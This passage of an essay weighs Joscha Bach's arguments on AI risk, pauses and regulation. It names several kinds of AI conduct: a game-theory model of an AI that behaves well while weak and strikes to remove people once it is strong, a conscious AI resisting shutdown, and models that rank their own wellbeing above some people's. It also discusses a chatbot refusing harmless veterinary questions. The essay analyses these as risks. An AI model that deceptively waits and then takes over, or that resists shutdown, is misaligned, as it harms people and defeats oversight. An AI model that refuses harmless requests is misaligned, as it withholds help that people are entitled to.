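At a weight of 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting only 14. So Bach is right that a long game can make cooperation sensible. But a long game doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if both players always defect, neither gains by changing alone.

The result depends on the victim surviving to retaliate. An AI that can remove people altogether faces no retaliation. Suppose it gets 5 points in the round when it strikes and *s* points in each later round, which it spends alone. The condition for cooperation becomes *w* ≥ 2/(5 − *s*). If *s* is 2, the AI must put a weight of at least two-thirds on the next round to cooperate. If *s* is 3 or more, no weight below 1 is enough. Above 3, patience makes the AI more dangerous, because a patient AI gives more weight to the rounds it will spend alone and so gains more from striking.

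If an attack might fail, the AI's choice depends on its chance of success. If being alone is worth 4 points a round and a failed attack leaves the AI with 1 point a round, a sufficiently patient AI will cooperate while that chance is below two-thirds and attack once it is higher. Its good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of what it will do later.

Trazzi raised a simpler version of the problem. He said the game is finite because people die, so he might gain by defecting against Bach in the last months of Bach's life. Bach called this the perspective of a tapeworm without offspring. He said winning this way is pointless because the purpose of life is to carry agency into the future. But an AI that removed people could carry plenty of agency into the future.

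Other AIs might punish an attacker, and Bach told Manifold that rogue AI would be opposed by other AI. But he also expects mature AIs to merge into one, which would leave no other AIs to punish an attacker.

The remaining possibility is that the AI would lose something it values if people were gone, which would keep *s* below 3. Bach hopes it will value consciousness, and so treat conscious people as partners. That might work, but then the AI's values protect people, and the repeated game adds little. An AI that valued consciousness in general could also decide that the Earth's resources would support more of it in other forms. Bach said only that a mind able to love people "might decide to keep us around".

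### Whether wise minds would agree

Another reason Bach expects good values is that he thinks fully informed minds would converge. He told Trazzi that if the two of them and Yudkowsky could upload themselves and shed all their delusions and limitations, they would end up with much the same perspective wherever they had started.

This conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Under this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would understand that people don't want to be turned into paperclips, but would have no reason to stop. It would also resist changing its goal, because a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

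On Manifold, Bach discussed some evidence that different learning systems converge on similar representations of the world. Researchers have found that neural networks with different designs learn to detect many of the same features in images, and there are similarities to the visual cortex. He described the hypothesis that any sufficiently general learning system, given enough data and computing power, will arrive at an equivalent model. But systems that represent the world in the same way can still have opposing goals, as when two copies of a chess program judge every position identically but play to beat each other.

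Bach's better argument is that a reflective mind can question its goals. He told Fridman that mature adults discover their values are only means to a world they like and to the aesthetics they prefer. Those aesthetics must come from somewhere. He has also said that they are what a person would take along when moving to a new substrate. If they survive the move, uploaded minds would keep different ultimate tastes and might not converge. If they don't, a mind that can rewrite anything about itself, including what gives it pleasure, has no obvious standard for deciding what to want.

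People revise their goals partly because they have so many. Bach counts hundreds of physiological needs, probably dozens of social ones and a few cognitive ones, and a person can use one to criticise another. An AI could start with a similar mixture, which would make it less like the paperclip maximizer. But somebody would have to choose the mixture, and that choice would be a form of control over the values the AI eventually reaches.

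The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Experiments on current models give a little evidence about which goals are likely. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether the choices fitted one consistent ranking. Larger models were more consistent, and their rankings were more alike. Some of the shared preferences were ugly, with certain models valuing lives in some countries above lives in others, or their own wellbeing above that of some people.

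These results support Bach's view that values come out of a process, since no developer chose the values these models expressed. They count against his description of present AI as taking on whatever character a prompt gives it. The models also converged on similar values without wisdom, probably because they had learned from much the same text. The researchers then retrained one model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with some success, so control can still change such values. However, answers to forced choices may not predict how a model acts, and none of these systems is the fully informed mind Bach imagines.

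### Building something like a cat

Bach's practical proposal is more cautious than his philosophy. He told Trazzi that it is not a very good idea to "wake up the internet" and hope for the best. He would first build his small, cat-like system under safety protocols like those of biotechnology. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms contain them and also develop vaccines, and Bach wants AI researchers to do the equivalent of both. Trazzi replied that some already do, by getting language models to lie and looking for signs that would reveal lying in other models.

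Bach said that cats make their own decisions but have a strong incentive to "play ball" with people, because otherwise they would have to find their own food. This is an odd example for someone who thinks only love can align an AI, because the cat he describes cooperates for food. An artificial cat could be safe for the same reason, as long as it needed people to feed it.

Bach's institute, CIMC, would use the artificial cat in its research into machine consciousness. If a small system came to recognise other conscious beings and cooperate with them without a reward, that would be evidence for self-alignment. But Bach hasn't said what result would justify releasing a larger system from containment. The repeated-game argument implies that good behaviour from a system too weak to do harm would not be enough.

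Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, thinks developers should do the opposite. He argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He opposes efforts to protect their welfare because he thinks telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. Bach told Fridman that an AI probably has to regard consciousness as important if it is to cooperate with conscious beings. A conscious AI that believed this would have a reason to care about its own survival, and so to resist being switched off.

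Suleyman's worry is a serious one for Bach's plan, which relies on containment at the start. Bach can reply that control will eventually fail, but that doesn't help with the systems of the next few years. However, Mazeika and colleagues found models that ranked their own wellbeing above some people's, even though nobody had deliberately taught them to. Avoiding the subject of AI welfare in training may therefore not be enough to prevent the problem.

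Leahy complained that Bach described a good outcome without explaining how anyone would get there. In their debate, he said that an AGI that shares human values would be good, but that it "doesn't happen by magic". Besides remarking that he expected to die anyway, Bach told Trazzi he agreed that good AGI will not appear by magic and that somebody has to build it. He said that plenty of people were already panicking about AI and too few were working on how to make it capable of sharing purposes with people, work he called the most important safety research in the world. A year later he told Manifold that people inside the large companies wanted to study machine consciousness but that the companies had political and business reasons to avoid it.

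Bach and Leahy agree that most of the work needed to make AI safe remains to be done. If Bach is right that hardly anyone is doing the most important research and that powerful golems will come first, he has as much reason as Leahy to want more time.

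## Regulation, pauses and the accelerationists

Bach opposes pausing AI research. When Trazzi suggested in 2023 that some slowing down would be good, Bach answered that AI research was "still too slow". Two years later, Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* reported that he told an audience at his institute he was "much more afraid that we don't build AI than that we build it". He argues that nobody can stop AGI and, separately, that delay wouldn't make it any safer.

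### Why he thinks nobody can stop it

Bach told The Inside View that AI is so useful that companies, hedge funds and people in basements will keep building it whatever any one government does. A country that holds back has to fear that a rival will get AGI first and control the world. He also speculated that somebody could already build AGI by wiring together a hundred copies of a freely available language model, each playing the role of a brain area. To rule this out, a government would have to roll back existing technology, perhaps by outlawing graphics processors above a certain size.

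He also said that a halt to work on large language models might push researchers towards methods that, like the brain, need far less data and hardware, and that these could be even more dangerous, presumably because they would be harder to detect.

That danger depends on methods nobody has developed yet. For now, developers train the leading models in enormous data centres on chips from a handful of manufacturers, and governments can find and count both the data centres and the chips. Trazzi agreed that a complete halt was impossible but thought a limit on chips could be good. According to MLST's summary of the debate with Leahy, Bach called global control of AI unrealistic, while Leahy thought regulation was worth exploring despite the difficulties. Bach's reasons are strong arguments against a permanent worldwide ban, but they don't show that a slower pace is impossible.

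### The nuclear precedent

Bach thinks nuclear weapons kept the peace between the Soviet Union and the West, and that the great powers had to build them once they were possible. In his view, non-proliferation only meant that states with the bomb kept others from getting it. His example is Ukraine, which gave up the weapons on its soil in return for promises it could not enforce.

The agreement he called the Belgrade Accord was the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. In it, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders but did not promise to defend them. Russia had also kept operational control of the warheads, so Ukraine gave up less of a deterrent than he implies. His main point still holds, since Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022.

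The wider record on nuclear weapons is less bleak. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The two strongest powers also accepted limits. They stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963, and the world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, mostly through their cuts. Treaties can therefore restrain powerful countries when each side can check on the other and both gain from the agreement.

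However, none of those treaties stopped anyone from building the first bomb, and the first AGI has yet to be built. Bach also told Trazzi that AI is not really comparable to nuclear weapons at this point. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium from a large plant, which makes it easier to police, and he doubts AI will always need anything so conspicuous.

### Whether delay makes technology better

Bach asked Trazzi, "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" Trazzi gave the Cuban missile crisis as an example, because people held back from nuclear war. Bach replied that nobody had scheduled a war and then postponed it.

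Bach used cars and the internet as examples. He said slower research would have given people the same dangerous cars, only later. He said it would have made the internet useless, because regulators would have caught up and required expensive approval for every new platform. Instead, lawmakers responded after harm occurred, for example with laws against child pornography online.

The record of American road safety partly supports him. Deaths per mile driven have fallen by about three-quarters since 1966, when Congress passed the first federal law on vehicle safety. But car crashes have killed more than three million Americans. The country could learn from them because each one killed only a few people, and everyone else could demand seat belts. Pessimists about AGI worry about an accident that would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

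His question also has good answers. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that spliced genes into bacteria, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Biologists also developed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and loosened them as the dangers turned out smaller than feared. By 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

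The feared outbreaks never happened, so nobody can prove that the pause prevented one. But the pause did little harm, and biologists ended it with the kind of containment rules Bach wants for his own cat-like AI.

The other case is thalidomide. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell this sedative, which was already on sale in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better safety data. While she held out, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where the company had handed out only trial samples. (East Germany, where Bach later grew up, refused to approve it too.)

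Congress responded in 1962 with a law that made companies prove a drug works before selling it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law for most of the drop. Some patients therefore waited longer for medicines that would have helped them.

Kelsey's delay saved children because patients in other countries took the drug first. This supports Bach's view that people learn about a technology from its use, but the view is hard to apply to AGI, which would affect the whole world wherever it was first used. Delaying AGI would help only if researchers could learn from weaker systems in the meantime, as the biologists did with weakened bacteria.

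### What waiting is worth

Some arithmetic shows what the two sides would have to believe. Suppose that AGI built now has some chance of turning out well, that AGI built later has a better one, and that waiting carries a risk of never building it at all. Waiting pays if

chance of a good outcome later × (1 − risk of losing the opportunity) > chance of a good outcome now.

| | Good outcome now | Good outcome later | Risk of losing the opportunity | Good outcome after waiting | Waiting pays if that risk is below |
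|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 30% | 20% | 24% | 67% |
| Optimist | 90% | 95% | 20% | 76% | 5% |

These figures are illustrations. Only the 10%, the higher of Trazzi's two guesses, comes from the debate, and Bach gives no numbers. With these estimates, the pessimist should wait and the optimist should not, even if they care about the same things.

The risk of waiting also depends on the length of the delay, so an argument against waiting for decades is not an argument against waiting for months. A 20% risk spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.74% a year. At that rate, the optimist should accept a one-year pause even if it raised the chance of a good outcome only from 90% to 90.7%.

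The sum also counts a world that never builds AGI as worthless, which is a matter of values. If such a world is worth a fraction *v* of a good outcome with AGI, waiting gives the optimist 76% + 20% × *v*, which is more than 90% when *v* is above 0.7. Leahy could well set *v* that high, since the people he loves would be alive. Bach would set it low, because he expects a civilisation without AI to crash and thinks conscious machines would be worth a great deal.

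Bach's two main claims here are in tension. He says that AGI is pretty much certain, and also that another slump in AI research might waste humanity's last chance to build it. If AGI is certain, there is almost no risk of losing it, and waiting does little harm. If a slump could end the chance for good, then people can stop AGI after all. He could reply that an economic collapse might prevent AGI even though no treaty can. But then the danger comes from the collapse, and he would need to show that a pause of a given length makes a collapse much more likely to come before AGI.

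### The rules he would accept

Bach is not against all regulation. He told Trazzi that a lot of AI regulation could be beneficial but that he didn't see how anyone could enact it at present. He suggested several rules:

- Laws should deal with actual uses and with problems that have already appeared.
- Every change in the law should come with a measurable goal and a deadline, say six months or five years. If it misses the goal, it lapses automatically.
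- Language models should have something like an R rating, so that adults can use them as freely as a library, while a model in a school or a bank sticks to its job.
- Open release is not a good idea for work on pathogens, though he thinks open-source software has done good in general. He had no opinion yet on open models that are smarter than people.

The second would be his first act as president of the United States, a job he said he was unsuited to. He would also consider penalties for lawmakers who pass a law despite knowing better. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) similarly proposes that a law on AI include ways to track its good and bad effects and adjust the law in response.

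Bach's version suits common harms much better than rare ones. If a law halved the yearly risk of some catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through five years without one would rise only from about 90% to 95%, so five quiet years would be almost no evidence of whether it worked. Lawmakers could use substitute measures, such as how often a dangerous system gets past its safeguards in tests, but they would have to choose those before the catastrophe that Bach wants them to wait for.

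A proposal discussed on Lawfare deals with this more directly. Because nobody knows how capable AI will be in ten years, governments would build the expertise to regulate it competently when they need to, without setting detailed rules now. That fits Bach's complaint about premature laws, and it doesn't require a disaster first.

By 2026 he had moved further towards competition. That June, in the Digital Disruption interview *Joscha Bach*, he told the host, Geoff Nielson, that each American state could run its own version of the FDA to see which did best. This might work for medicines, since a bad approval would mostly hurt patients in the state that gave it, but a dangerous AI system wouldn't stay in the state that approved it.

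### Green teams

Many AI companies use red teams, which attack a product before its release to find out how it could do harm. Bach thinks every company with a red team also needs a green team to work out what people lose when the company prevents something. He argues that a red team would have stopped the internet, because it could have listed endless ways for the internet to go wrong and nobody would have been counting the benefits.

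His best example is a sick dog whose vets had no diagnosis. The owner described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which suggested one. A vet agreed, and the dog survived. Later, Bach said, ChatGPT refused to answer such questions because it couldn't give medical advice. Refusing looks safe only because nobody hears about the dogs that die as a result. Peltzman made much the same complaint about the FDA.

Bach said that no company had an incentive to do this. That seems wrong, since a chatbot that refuses harmless requests loses customers, and developers such as Anthropic now measure how often their models do so. His claim is more plausible for regulators and ethics committees, who are blamed for harm they allow but rarely for benefits they block.

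He applied the idea less well when Trazzi asked what share of AI spending should go to safety. Bach asked how much money should go into making sure films about AI are safe, and said that spending half of Hollywood's budget on preventing harm would kill the industry. But the systems he expects can act on their own, unlike films. A green team that took his predictions seriously would also have to count what people lose if development goes badly.

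In 2023 he called ChatGPT "pretty shitty compared to what it could be", and blamed much of this on OpenAI's efforts to satisfy people worried about safety. Three years later he told Nielson that AI had turned out much safer and more widely available than he had expected. He also praised the companies for tuning their models to be kind, which he said they got no credit for. This probably included some of the kind of tuning he used to mock.

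### How his warnings have held up

In 2023, Trazzi reminded Bach of his claim in the debate with Leahy that European regulation would wreck 80% of AI research. Trazzi was quoting from memory, but Bach did not correct him. The final text of the EU's AI Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Companies may still do less research if the rules make their products less profitable, but nobody has shown a loss near 80%.

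The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort CVs or assess loan applications, were due to start in August 2026 but have been postponed. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called the Act a "source of uncertainty" (Nugent, 2025, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*). The European Commission then proposed a delay after intense pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration, according to AIhub's *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act* (2025). Talks were still open on 6 May 2026, when the Bavarian government's *Moratorium für den AI Act in greifbarer Nähe* (2026) warned that, without a deal, companies would face the rules on 2 August. Negotiators reached a deal in time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

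Bach could take the postponement as proof that Europe legislated too early. But lawmakers also changed course before most of the damage he feared could happen, although they revised the deadlines more than the rules.

Bach was wrong about emotion recognition. He told Trazzi that, under one part of the proposed law, "AI cannot be used to model emotions", and that this would rule out useful tools for psychology and for monitoring his own mental states. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere it allows emotion recognition under conditions, so Bach could use an app to track his own moods. He didn't discuss employers using such apps on their staff.

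His view on pathogens has also dated. Trazzi asked whether a chatbot might help someone create a new virus. Bach answered that a chatbot's help was "not better than the papers at the moment, but worse", and that the hard part was building a laboratory and gaining practice. Trazzi replied that this might change by 2025.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons. That July OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "high" risk category for biology. Both companies called these steps precautions, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions therefore don't prove Bach wrong about the importance of laboratory skill. But he was talking about the models of 2023, and within two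 years the companies were no longer willing to rely on that argument.

### Yudkowsky and the campaign for a pause

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Bach said that Yudkowsky's fear made "total sense" from Yudkowsky's own perspective. He compared that perspective to Ted Kaczynski's. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, thought technological society was bound to destroy nature and itself. Bach stressed that Yudkowsky would not send anyone a bomb, but he worried that a frightened reader might turn violent after Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which called for a worldwide halt to training large AI systems.

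The comparison is unfair in an important way. Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society. Yudkowsky has long hoped that technology will let people live far longer and spread into space, and he wants to stop one technology because he thinks it would prevent that. He is much closer to Bach than to Kaczynski on the value of progress in general.

Fridman mentioned Yudkowsky's advice that young people should prepare for a short life. Bach thought this useless, because people should bet on the futures in which they are still around, just as nobody can collect on a bet that the financial system will disappear. His argument is sensible for personal decisions such as saving for a pension, but it has no bearing on whether to pause AI, because taking precautions against a disaster doesn't mean betting that it will happen.

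By 2026 Bach was talking more about the AI doom movement than about its arguments. He told Nielson that newspapers attack AI because it threatens their business, and that people who expect AI to kill everyone have organised through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark. He said they had lobbied in the European Union, were pressing Senator Bernie Sanders for moratoria on data centres, and welcomed anything that delays AI. Tegmark took a more specific position in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate presented by Shapira, where he argued for banning superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

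That condition might never be met, which would be a good objection. Instead, Bach told Nielson that the argument for doom seems to make sense to very logical people, and that people notice its flaws through gut feeling or an understanding of complex systems. That reply doesn't identify a mistake in the argument. Complexity makes confident predictions less reliable, whether of doom or of a good outcome.

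### His relation to effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its followers want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose central control of it. Its best-known voice is Based Beff Jezos, an X account run by Guillaume Verdon, a co-founder of Extropic. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) recounts how Forbes revealed his identity. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists the investor Marc Andreessen as a supporter of the movement and AI safety as one of its chief adversaries.

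Like the accelerationists, Bach wants faster progress, distrusts central regulators and describes life as a struggle with entropy. In his debate with Leahy on Machine Learning Street Talk, Verdon warned about over-legislation and centralised control, as Bach does. A reader commenting under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* wrote that Verdon doesn't expect a murderous AI, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. Bach hopes that a conscious AI would reason similarly.

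But he doubts the movement's main argument for safety. As Bach understands e/acc, many competing AIs will hold each other in check, much as rival companies and governments do, so people should build in every direction at once. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that when one of the movement's leading thinkers asked him about this idea at dinner, he called it "a very beautiful position" and said he suspected it was wrong.

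He had made the same point in a Twitter joke in which two dangerous imagined AIs, the paperclip maximizer and Roko's basilisk (which punishes everyone who didn't help to create it), fight each other forever while people enjoy free paperclips and a pleasant afterlife. His serious objection is that mature AIs would merge, which would end the balance between them, although he has also counted on other AIs to oppose rogue ones.

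The two also differ over markets. The same reader says that trust in markets to align AI is what mainly divides accelerationists from their opponents. Bach defends capitalism as the best system so far for allocating resources, and he praised Elon Musk's record to Nielson at some length. But he doesn't think trade can make a superior AI care about people. He also told Nielson that some of the more radical technology leaders want tight cities that admit only "the good risks", and that society needs a social contract that includes everyone.

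When Trazzi raised the political compass, Bach put e/acc in the libertarian right-wing corner and himself "somewhat in the hippie quadrant", on the side of freedom and love. His 2026 views on housing, medicine and the FDA are much more libertarian than that suggests. One dinner and a shared dislike of regulators don't make him an accelerationist, and he disagrees with the movement on the most important question, why AI would be safe.

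Trazzi worried more about Bach's influence than his label. He pointed out that far more money was going into building AI than into making it safe. If Bach told Fridman's millions of listeners that the risk wasn't real, Trazzi argued, fewer of them would work on safety. Bach answered that Trazzi was the one likely to "lock in a future that is much worse", with more suffering. Trazzi said he didn't want to lock anything in, only to improve the odds.
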